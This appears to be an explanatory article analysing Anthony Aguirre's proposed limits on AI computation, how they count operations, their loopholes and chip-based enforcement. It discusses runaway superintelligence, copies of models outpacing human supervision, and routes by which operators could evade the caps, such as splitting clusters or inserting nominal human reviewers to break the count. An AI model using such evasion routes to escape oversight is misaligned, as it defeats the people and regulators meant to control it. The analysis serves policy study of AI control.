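# Anthony Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on AI systems

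## What the proposal limits and how it counts computation

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments set two hard limits on AI computation. The total cap would limit all the computation behind any AI output to about 10^27 arithmetic operations. The rate cap would limit a running system to about 10^20 operations per second in producing its outputs.

Anthony Aguirre is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-created the forecasting site Metaculus. He is also president and chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, according to the institute's *Anthony Aguirre* page. The essay gives his own views, which he says are compatible with the institute's official position but not a statement of it. He argues that nobody should build AGI or superintelligence for now.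 He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level, and superintelligence as AI that goes beyond that.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores with limited precision. FLOP measure an amount of computation, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed, as kilometres per hour do. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and Aguirre puts it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, which took the original GPT-4 about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word).

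The caps are one of four measures in the essay:

- Compute accounting: developers of large systems measure and report the computation that goes into training and running them.
- Caps: governments set hard limits on the total and on the rate.
- Liability: developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous answer for any harm, whether or not anyone can show fault.
- Tiered regulation: a licensing agency asks more of a developer as a system becomes more capable, up to guarantees of safety before training starts.

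Aguirre thinks the caps can probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence. But he considers a limit on computation too blunt to prevent a dangerous AGI unless governments set it quite low, so his proposal also uses liability and regulation for that purpose.

Accounting, caps and liability each have two numerical thresholds, one for total computation and one for computation per second. The tiers of regulation depend instead on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, except that the top tier reuses the figures from the caps.

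| Threshold | Total | Rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | Above either figure, the developer reports to a regulator |
| Safe harbour | 10^26 FLOP at most | 10^19 FLOP/s at most | Below both, the developer faces only ordinary, fault-based liability |
| Cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Above either figure, prohibition |

The safe-harbour figures are upper bounds because Aguirre says only that the threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps. Governments could raise or lower either cap from its starting value. When he wrote the proposal, no developer had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model.

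A system above either cap falls in RT-4, the highest of five risk tiers, which bars both training and deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap. RT-4 could be read as covering only AGI systems, because the tier below it is for AGI and its own entry covers any model that "also exceeds" one of the caps. But the main text limits the computation behind any AI output, not just AGI's. This broader reading is more likely, since Aguirre wants limits that are as unambiguous as possible, and a cap that applied only to AGI would first require everyone to agree on what AGI is.

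### How the count works

Aguirre sets out the exact method for counting computation in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical supplement on the essay's website. It works backwards from a single output. The output's *compute causal graph* is the set of all digital computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. This includes inference, the training of the model, the preparation of the data and any computation that shaped the input. If part of the input or the training data came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back through earlier models. The tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. An earlier computation with a possible physical path to the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

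Two quantities follow from the graph. *Output Compute* is the sum of everything in it, and the total cap applies to this. The *Inference Compute Rate* is the speed at which Output Compute grows from one output to the next. If C1 and C2 are the Output Compute of two successive outputs, which appear at times t1 and t2, then

rate = (C2 − C1) / (t2 − t1).

Training contributes equally to C1 and C2, so it cancels out in the subtraction, and the rate measures only new computation. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP and one trained with 10^24 FLOP have the same rate if they use the same amount of computation on their next answer in the same time.

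The graph's broad reach matters most for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another that took more computation to train. Under a narrow count, the developer reports only the computation used to train the second model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that this kind of reuse lets developers match an existing model with up to roughly ten times less computation, and cites one small model, MiniMA, whose makers distilled it from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with fifty times less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes the accounting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving this loophole open, and recommends counting everything a developer spends upstream of the final system. Aguirre's rule closes the loophole in the same way. If a developer trains a teacher model with 9.5 ×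 10^26 FLOP and then distils a student from it with another 10^26, a narrow count gives the student only 10^26, far under the cap. Aguirre's count gives it 1.05 × 10^27, which makes it illegal, although the teacher is legal and probably more capable. This is harsh for a small model, but any softer rule would reopen the loophole.

The proposal makes one generous exception for developers who train several models. If a person judges most of the models to be failures and discards them, the computation used to train them does not count towards the model that is kept. If a program chooses which model to keep, a different result in any trial could have changed the choice, so the definition includes every trial in the graph.

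### What the two caps allow over time

The rate cap sets a minimum time for each answer, based on how much computation it requires. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second, an answer that requires 10^22 FLOP must take at least 100 seconds, however many chips the operator owns, while one that requires 10^20 FLOP must take at least one second.

Together the caps also limit how long a system can work alone. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system would reach the total cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if it had used no computation beforehand. But training counts toward the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^26 FLOP for training, only 10^26 remains, and a system running at the rate cap without human input would use that up in 10^6 seconds, a little under 12 days. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 116 days.

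Because of the qualification "without human input", the tracing stops at any substantially new instruction written by a person who has read the results. The count then drops to the model's training plus whatever the system does next, but it drops that far only if the system does not carry its own notes forward. Twelve days of memory files, for example, stay in the graph if they still shape the next answer.

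This analysis assumes the version of the cap in the main text, which covers the total computation going into any output. Appendix B, which gives an example of how the limits could be put into practice, instead refers to "a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training", as does the entry for RT-4. If the cap covers only training, the model in the example is legal at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and may run at the rate cap indefinitely. The 12-day limit applies only if the cap covers total computation. Aguirre probably intended that version, since he defines Output Compute with some care and a cap on training alone would have little use for the definition. But a law copied from Appendix B would cap only training.

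The rate cap also has a gap, because Aguirre words it to cover outputs and not training runs. A developer could train at 10^21 FLOP/s and use the full 10^27 FLOP in under 12 days, while a run held to the rate cap would need 116. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the model repeatedly produces answers, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model accordingly. Those answers are outputs in the ordinary sense, so a statute would have to settle whether the rate cap applies to them.

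### From operations to chips

Inspectors can see chips but not operations, so the rate cap has to be converted into a number of chips. NVIDIA lists the H100, the standard AI chip when Aguirre wrote, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because half of the model's weights are zero. Ordinary "dense" work runs at half that speed, about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the rate cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed.

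The number of bits matters because a chip performs more operations per second when each number is shorter and less precise. Aguirre uses 16-bit numbers as the standard and adds that someone should establish conversion factors for other lengths. A footnote to his essay illustrates the need for them. It equates the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of the newer B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit numbers, but the B200 figure is too low. NVIDIA lists a board of eight B200s at 36 petaFLOP/s (3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) for 16-bit work with sparsity, which means 18 petaFLOP/s without it, or 2.25 per chip. At that speed, it takes 444 chips to reach 10^18 FLOP/s. The B200 figure is about right only for 4-bit numbers, at which each chip does 9 petaFLOP/s and 111 chips are enough. Aguirre seems to have measured the two chips by different standards.

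The same arithmetic for the cap itself, with Rubin, the generation that NVIDIA now has in full production, gives this:

| Chip and number format | Dense peak speed per chip | Chips at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 101,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 44,400 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 11,100 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 25,000 |
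| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2,900 |

The choice of number format changes the count by a factor of four for the B200 and nearly nine for Rubin. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre of 40,000 Rubin chips that would reach 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. Using the whole site for one task would therefore reach 1.6 times the cap if counted at 16 bits and 14 times the cap if counted at 4 bits.

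An obvious way to convert between precisions is to weight each operation by its number of bits, so that a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's B200 chip then scores 2.25 petaFLOP/s whether its 4-bit or 16-bit speed is used. But Rubin scores more than twice as high on the weighted 4-bit count as on the 16-bit one, because NVIDIA has sped up 4-bit arithmetic much more than 16-bit. Any fixed conversion factor would need revising as chip designs change.

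Chips run real workloads below their listed peak because they wait for data and for each other. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the gap depends on the whole system around the chip, including the network and the software, so the same hardware can deliver very different amounts of computation in two configurations. If an operator achieves 40 per cent of peak, 100,000 H100s put only 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s into outputs, and it takes 250,000 of them to reach the cap.

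American regulators also had to decide how to count computation for a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report any cluster (a group of chips joined by fast connections) with that theoretical maximum. Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* that the order left the precision unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, then proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that kept the theoretical maximum, excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The order was rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

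Peak speed suited the government's reporting requirement, which concerned what a cluster could do. Aguirre's definition concerns the computation "used to produce the next output", which is achieved speed. Someone has to measure that speed, because it can't be determined from a list of purchases. A regulator could instead use peak speed as a safe overestimate, but this would hold inefficient operators well below the real limit.

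### What counts as one output

The definition divides computation by the time between outputs but doesn't specify what counts as an output. A language model produces text one token at a time, so an output could be a single token or a finished answer. The choice makes no difference for a steady stream of text. At GPT-4's 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, the cap allows about 180,000 tokens per second under either reading.

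The period over which computation is averaged matters when a system works in bursts. For example, a system might compute at 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for one second and then idle for nine, producing one answer every ten seconds. Its average rate over a whole answer is 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the cap, but its rate measured token by token during the burst is five times the cap.

Read literally, the wording also allows more computation after a longer pause. If a system has been idle for an hour when a question comes in, at least 3,600 seconds have passed since its last output, so the formula allows it to use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP on the reply. A cluster of a million H100s could do that much in six minutes, at ten times the rate the cap is supposed to allow. Measuring over a fixed window, such as any ten seconds of operation, would remove the problem, and so would starting the clock when the computation starts.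 Aguirre offers the definitions as an example of a possible accounting standard, which leaves gaps like this one for a standards body to fill. The length of the window is still part of the limit, because a cap averaged over a day would constrain very different things from one averaged over a second.

### Shared clusters and teams of agents

When many people share the same machines, counting backwards from each output gives a much lower rate than counting the whole cluster. Suppose 200,000 H100s, running at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, serve a million unrelated users. In one of his examples, Aguirre gives a shortcut for a network doing inference at a steady rate, which treats the speed of the whole cluster as the Inference Compute Rate. By that shortcut, the service runs at twice the limit. But the causal graph for one user's answer includes only the model's training, that user's question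 and the operations that produced the reply, not what other users asked at the same moment. Each user's share averages 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 1/500,000 of the limit.

The shortcut fits a cluster that works on one task, so it is wrong for this case. A regulator might still like it, because cluster size is much easier to check. The operator could then easily comply by splitting the machines into separate clusters, each under the cap, and serving the same users as before. Under the exact definition, the operator has to give a clear reason to believe that the users' computations are independent. This is harder, because the computations share chips, memory and a scheduler that sets the order of requests, all of which are possible physical paths from one user's work to another's answer.

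Suppose 10,000 AI agents, each running at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, exchange messages as they work on a common project. Each agent alone would run at 1/5,000 of the limit. But a message from one agent can change what another writes next, so the sender's computation is included in the receiver's graph. If all the agents message one another, each output soon depends on the whole team's computation, and the rates add up to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, double the limit. The total is the same whether the agents run in one building or fifty, and even if each has a separate account with a different cloud company. The shortcut based on cluster speed would miss a team scattered in this way.

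The sum is this simple only if the agents write to each other constantly. If they work separately for a day and then pool their results, the first output after pooling adds about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of new history at once. Dividing that by the few seconds since the previous output gives an absurdly high rate, even though the team's average speed has not changed. Here too, the definition needs to average over a window of time, and the window must be long for slow collaborations.

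Ten thousand people who each use an AI assistant and write to one another can be counted differently, even if their assistants do as much computing as the agents. If a person substantially rewrites what an assistant drafted, the chain breaks and the next assistant's count starts again from its own training. If people forward the drafts unread, the chain continues and the rates add up as before. Appendix A doesn't specify how much a person must change to break the chain, so an operator who wanted to run a large team of agents under the cap would have an incentive to put people between the agents and require as little of those people as the regulator would accept.

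## Why limit speed, and why at 10^20

Aguirre gives one rationale for both caps: total computation is a proxy for capability and risk, a very imperfect one, but one that inspectors can measure. That accounts for the total cap and leaves the rate cap without a reason of its own. The reasons are scattered through the essay and its earlier versions. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

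1. People cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do.
2. A model becomes more capable when it does more computation on each answer, so a limit on training alone leaves a gap.
3. Many fast copies of a model, sharing what they learn, could together amount to a superintelligence.
4. A single limit on FLOP/s restrains speed, computation per answer and the number of copies.

### Supervising a faster system

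In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, which he later rewrote as *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2024) asks the reader to imagine running a large company. A chief executive can't follow everything, but with the right staff can still understand the big picture and make decisions. Aguirre then supposes that everyone else in the company works at 100 times the executive's speed. A one-hour meeting takes 100 hours of the staff's time, or two and a half working weeks. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than a month passes for them. Aguirre connects this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. Roughly, a controller needs as many ways to adjust a system as the system has ways to vary, and someone who makes a few decisions a day can make very few adjustments.

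One objection is that people already control machines much faster than themselves. The people in charge of a payroll program decide beforehand what it may do, check samples of its output rather than every step, and stop it if something goes wrong. On this view, control depends on how much an AI system can do between approvals, and a developer can always make a fast system wait. Aguirre partly agrees. He would let ordinary programs and narrow components run very fast and slow down only the most powerful and general parts. But he doubts that the waiting would last. An executive whose competitors use fast AI falls further behind with every pause, so the human role may shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

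Aguirre uses a story to question whether a second AI system could do the supervising at the same speed. In the story, a fern gets a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover seems to work, but whether the company does what the fern wants depends almost entirely on how much the people at the top happen to care about ferns. The story is not evidence, and it assumes that nobody in the chain can check on the next person up. Relying on AI supervisors would require showing that such checks work.

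Speed is only part of the problem. If a supervisor can't understand a system's plans, slowing the system down won't make them understandable. Aguirre also notes that current AI systems already produce output at ten times human speed, so any speed at which supervision fails is presumably higher than that. He has since written a second essay on control. According to Keep the Future Human, *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

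### More computation per answer

If a law capped only training, a developer could stop training just below the limit and then make the system more capable by using more computation for each answer. The essay's examples are o1 and o3, OpenAI models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and do better when they reason for longer.

The total cap already seems to close this gap, since the main text counts computation at inference towards it. The rate cap then affects only how long the operator has to wait, which is up to 104 days for a single answer from a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. A company might well wait that long for a drug design or a mathematical proof. One day at the rate cap allows 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 40 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

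The delays from a rate cap add up in work where each step depends on the one before. In AI research, for example, a team designs an experiment, runs it, reads the result and designs the next. Suppose each step takes a day at the cap but would take an hour on a cluster 24 times as fast. A hundred steps then take 100 days instead of about four, which gives outsiders a chance to notice and intervene. So the rate cap can slow a runaway even though it doesn't limit the quality of any one answer. The rate cap matters more if the total cap covers only training, as in Appendix B, because it is then the only limit on computation at inference.

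### Many copies at once

In the 2024 essay, Aguirre argues that once one AI system performs broadly at the level of human experts, running many copies of it in parallel and at high speed "would probably constitute a superintelligence". He reasons that the copies could share knowledge far more efficiently than people can. He cites neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's point that copies of a network can pass what they learn directly to each other by exchanging updates to their weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned. Aguirre also defines superintelligence partly by comparison with groups. His example is a system better at theoretical physics than the whole community of theoretical physicists and their institutions, and a large enough team of copies might meet that standard.

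Adding workers doesn't always add ability, though. A thousand competent physicists can't replace an Einstein, and adding people doesn't speed up a problem whose steps must be done in order. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so additional copies are likely to miss what the first one missed. Aguirre observes that the world is already full of very smart people, who are "more-or-less manageable".

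High speed partly addresses this, because a fast copy also finishes the ordered steps sooner. Hinton's point is harder to apply because it describes copies that are still learning. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before deploying it, and the copies then exchange text. The premise is most convincing for work that divides into many separate attempts with easily checked results, such as searching software for security flaws, and weaker for work that depends on one unusual idea.

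### One number for three things

A standard approximation for language models shows how far a single limit can restrain all three:

rate ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second × parallel streams.

Parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, mostly the weights. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which gives the factor of two. A stream is one copy of the model producing one sequence of text. The formula leaves out the extra computation of looking back over a long text, so true rates are somewhat higher.

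The cap limits the product, so an operator can raise one factor by lowering another. The table shows what 10^20 FLOP/s allows. It takes human speed as 7 tokens per second, Aguirre's figure for keeping up with human thought. The model in the middle row is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second in total | Streams at human speed | Streams at 100 times human speed |
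|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6.2 × 10^9 | 890 million | 8.9 million |
| 405 billion | 1.2 × 10^8 | 18 million | 180,000 |
| 10 trillion | 5 × 10^6 | 710,000 | 7,100 |

The cap therefore permits the situation the executive faces. An operator could run 180,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on one project, each at 100 times human speed. To forbid even one such copy, a government would have to set the cap below 5.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a little over half of what a single H100 can do.

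In practice, memory limits the speed of a single stream of tokens more than arithmetic does. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, explain that the chips must reload the parameters from memory for every token. They calculate that eight H100s cannot give one user 33 tokens per second, the pace of a very fast reader, from a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. At 20 tokens per second, the chips would use less than 5 per cent of their arithmetic capacity.

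If a regulator counts peak speed rather than achieved speed, the 18 million streams fall to about 6 million when the chips achieve a third of their peak speed, and to fewer than a million when they achieve 5 per cent.

A limit on tokens per second for each stream would address supervision more directly. Aguirre mentions tokens as a possible unit for licensing inference, but developers decide what counts as a token and could comply by packing more into each one. A limit on FLOP/s instead restrains the combined amount of work, which is the number of copies that can cooperate multiplied by how much computation each one does.

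### How the figure rose from 10^16 to 10^20

The numbers changed a good deal between versions of the essay:

| Version | Total limit | Rate limit | H100s at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Unspecified (N) | Unspecified (M), with 10^16 FLOP/s as an illustration | 10 |
| September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10 |
| March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 |

From 2024 to 2025, the total limit rose tenfold and the rate limit ten-thousandfold.

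The older cap of 10^16 FLOP/s fairly clearly came from Aguirre's estimate that a system like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person. At 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token and 7 tokens per second, it needs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the older cap would have held GPT-4 to roughly two and a half times human speed. This fits his statement in the 2024 essay that, under a speed limit, the most powerful and general parts of a system "would not dramatically outstrip humans". He dropped that statement from the corresponding passage in 2025. By the same estimate, the new cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 10,000 to 100,000 streams at human speed.

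Aguirre doesn't derive 10^20 in the 2025 essay. He comes closest in a footnote about o3 and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle, while competent people need 10 to 100 seconds. Dividing the computation by the time gives about 10^20 FLOP/s as the rate at which o3 would solve the puzzles as fast as a person. If this is the source of the new cap, Aguirre kept his old principle that the strongest model should run at human speed, and applied it to a model that needs far more computation. But this is an inference from two matching numbers, and Aguirre doesn't make the connection.

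Another possible reason for the change is practical. By Aguirre's account, GPT-4 needed about 128 A100s, the NVIDIA chip before the H100, to answer at a satisfactory speed. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they total 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, nearly four times the old cap. A regulator who applied that cap to whole clusters would have had to ban a model that Aguirre wanted people to keep using.

The caps also served a different purpose by 2025. In the 2024 essay, they were the first and foundational step in holding AI near its level at the time. In the 2025 proposal, Aguirre uses liability and regulation to deal with AGI and describes the computation limit as "a hard backstop", which can be much looser. He may also care less about the exact number than about having a limit at all, since both starting values are adjustable and the summary on Keep the Future Human describes the caps without figures.

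### A mistake in the estimate of human speed

The figure of 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per GPT-4 token is almost certainly a thousand times too high. It appears to come from the SemiAnalysis report, which Patel and Wong published for paying subscribers. The report's details leaked within a day (The Decoder, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, 2023). In a copy that the GitHub user ykk648 (2023) posted under the report's title, GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters and "~560 TFLOPs" for each token. The leaked information Aguirre cites has the same 560 figure and the same number of chips, 128, as this copy.

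The two numbers in that line are inconsistent. The same copy gives two operations per parameter, so 280 billion parameters give 560 billion operations, which is 560 gigaFLOP (5.6 × 10^11), not 560 teraFLOP. The prefix is probably wrong.

The report's training figures confirm that 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token is too high. According to ykk648's copy, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens with 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If processing each token had taken 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, a single pass through them would have required 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 340 times the computation for the whole training run. The 128 A100s don't support that figure either, because OpenAI regularly used a cluster of that size to process more than 4,000 streams at once.

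With the prefix corrected, GPT-4 needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to match human speed. The old cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would have allowed around 2,500 streams at that speed, or one stream 2,500 times faster if the memory were fast enough, so it would not have held GPT-4 close to a human pace. The new cap allows about 26 million streams at human speed, for a total of 180 million tokens per second, compared with 180,000 using Aguirre's figure. Aguirre also said his estimate matched rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, but the corrected figure for GPT-4 is about a thousandth of that.

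The o3 estimate may be too high as well. At the corrected figure for GPT-4's FLOP per token, 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP is enough to generate 2 to 18 billion tokens, which is a lot of reasoning for one visual puzzle. Unless o3 was a much larger model or did generate that many tokens, it could match people on these puzzles at well under 10^20 FLOP/s.

### What the cap can do against a runaway

Aguirre concedes that only a quite low limit is likely to prevent a dangerous AGI. The corrected arithmetic makes this concession larger than he probably intended. Running one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at human speed takes less than a hundredth of the operations per second that an H100 can perform. If a model of that size can be an AGI, no speed limit that still allows an AI industry will keep it from running.

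A runaway to superintelligence would presumably take far more work than one copy can do. If none of the 10^27 FLOP went into training, the total cap would allow 5.6 million years of human-speed output from a model of this size before a person had to step in. The rate cap determines how quickly the model can produce that output. It would take 116 days at 10^20 FLOP/s, and 32 years at 10^18 FLOP/s, the rate at which Aguirre would only require developers to report.

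## Enforcement through chips, companies and treaties

A rate cap works only if someone can measure how fast a system is running and stop it when it exceeds the cap. Aguirre would enforce the cap through chips because software is easy to copy, change and send across borders. Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Keep the Future Human, only ASML makes the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and NVIDIA, AMD, Google and a few others design them. A government that can set conditions for these companies can reach most of the world's AI computation without visiting every buyer.

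Chips can also carry a secret cryptographic key that their owner cannot read. The chip signs messages with the key, which lets a remote party check that a message came from that chip. Similar security features stop a chip from running software that its manufacturer has not approved. Apple locks stolen phones in this way, and Intel and IBM sell processors with capacity that they can unlock remotely. Aguirre would give a similar power over AI chips to a "governor", by default the company that sold them.

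### What each mechanism does to the rate

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to have each chip's hardware restrict it to connecting with chips on an approved list. If the lists allow no more than 100,000 H100s to connect to one another, their cluster can't exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, whatever it is computing. This works well against large training runs, because chips that train one model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

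Restricting fast connections between chips works much less well against many copies of a finished model, because the copies can cooperate by exchanging text. At the rate cap, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B produces about 120 million tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is half a gigabyte per second, while the fast link on a single H100 carries up to 900 gigabytes per second. An operator could therefore split the copies between several permitted clusters, even in different cities, and connect them over ordinary networks.

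A metered licence lets a chip do a set amount of computation, after which it stops until the governor sends another licence. Because the licence limits the amount of computation rather than its speed, the governor has to control the rate through the timing of the licences. If 200,000 H100s each get a licence for 12 hours of work a day, they average 10^20 FLOP/s over the day but run at twice that speed while they are on. Shorter licences come closer to a true speed limit.

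Aguirre also wants governors to be able to set a maximum inference speed directly. One method he suggests in the 2024 essay is to require a minimum time between successive computations when the next step takes more than a threshold amount of computation, so only large models would have to wait. The wait has to depend on the size of the step. If a step takes 10^18 FLOP, a pause of 0.01 seconds limits the system to 10^20 FLOP/s, but if the developer uses 10^20 FLOP per step, the same pause allows 10^22 FLOP/s.

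Location checks rely on the speed of light. The governor sends the chip a message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the governor measures the time t that this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light (c, about 300,000 km per second) and the message makes a round trip, the chip must be less than tc/2 away. Aguirre's footnote gives a bound of tc, which is twice as large. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Extra delay only makes a chip look farther away, so an operator can't use it to make a distant chip look close. The governor can use the location to determine which country's law applies and where to send an inspector, but a location check doesn't limit how fast the chip computes.

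In attested training, chips produce a signed record of the code, data and computation that went into a model. Aguirre wants developers eventually to attach a signed record of the total computation and its rate to every output as well. A model that receives another model's output could then add that model's total to its own, as his counting method requires. This is probably the best way to follow a team of agents across several sites, or to tell one large system from many small ones on a shared cluster. A chip can count its own operations, but the count alone doesn't show whether one user's answer influenced another's. The method fails if someone passes on the text without the record, so a regulator would still need audits and penalties.

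### What existing chips can do

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and he cites reports from RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American think tanks. Those reports mainly concern export controls, which have to stop chips from working for the wrong buyer. A rate cap requires more detailed measurement because it has to limit how fast the chips run for an approved buyer.

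*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most concrete design for current chips. It develops "offline licensing", an idea from the RAND and CNAS reports. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and allows it a number of clock cycles (the ticks that time a chip's operations). The chip checks the signature, records the licence as used and runs until it has used the allowed cycles. The owner can carry the file into a data centre that has no internet connection.

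The design needs firmware that the chip can verify, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and memory that an attacker can't easily change. NVIDIA's documentation implies that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the update could reach new and existing chips within a year. A better-protected version in hardware would take two to four years. Petrie based these rough estimates on public documents and says the details needed to settle them aren't public.

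Even if the estimates are right, this design gives only crude control over speed. Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been on, not how many operations it has done. Petrie chose them because the aim was to switch chips on or off. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run a chip for about six days at 1.8 billion cycles per second.

Limited memory on the chip could force the licences to last even longer. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits to record used licences. With 100 bits, one per licence, and a working life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days, so a governor who wanted to stop a cluster might have to wait more than two weeks. Aguirre, by contrast, has in mind something close to continuous renewal. Petrie suggests an alternative in which the chip sends a fresh request each time, so it needs no record of old licences, but someone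 has to answer every request.

Without new hardware, the design is also vulnerable to physical tampering. Tampering is less of a problem for enforcing a rate cap than for preventing smuggling, because anyone evading the cap would have to alter tens of thousands of chips to run one system above 10^20 FLOP/s. A firmware flaw would be worse, since it could affect every chip at once.

Precise counts of operations, strong protection against tampering and signed records for each output probably need new hardware designs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposed by Petrie and others in 2025, would put a separate processor beside the AI chip to monitor its use, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists practical constraints on any such hardware: it adds cost, it must not interfere with cooling, and it should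 work in data centres that developers keep off the internet for security.

### From an American request to an international agency

Appendix B of the essay gives an example of how governments could introduce the limits in four stages:

1. **Pause.** The US government asks companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
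2. **Oversight and licensing.** Within about a year, developers register all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chipmakers build in a requirement for regular remote permission on any fast cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The governor reports how much computation its chips have done to the agency that keeps the register.
3. **International agreement.** The US, China and any other country that can manufacture advanced chips set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Members impose the same requirements on their own chipmakers and restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-members.
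4. **Enforcement.** The chips report directly to the agency as well as to the governor. The agency agrees limits with its members, which then give them legal force. It can lower the limits if algorithms improve, or raise them if that is safe.

The rate cap has no legal force until the fourth stage. The pause covers only training, and the second stage gives the governor the means to limit speed but doesn't set a maximum. If the talks with China took five years, an American company could run a system at 10^21 FLOP/s throughout. The main text instead proposes that each jurisdiction impose both caps itself, and the US could easily impose the rate cap by making it a condition of permission in the second stage.

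Aguirre describes the plan as minimally invasive because only a few major companies would face requirements. That is true of the companies that sell chips, but a university or a bank could own a cluster of 250 Rubin chips, which reaches 10^18 FLOP/s and fits in four of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. The owner would then need regular permission to use it.

Far fewer sites can reach the cap. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, roughly enough to reach the cap at peak speed. Newer chips need much less power for the same speed. In NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data centre, about 62 megawatts' worth of Rubin chips would reach the cap, and a one-gigawatt site built the same way would reach 16 times the cap. Inspectors can find sites this large by their electricity use. But a site breaks the limit only if its operator devotes enough of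 its computing power to one system, which electricity use doesn't show.

### American chip law in 2026

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which could lead the government to require one of Aguirre's mechanisms, the location check. The act has a different purpose, which is to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

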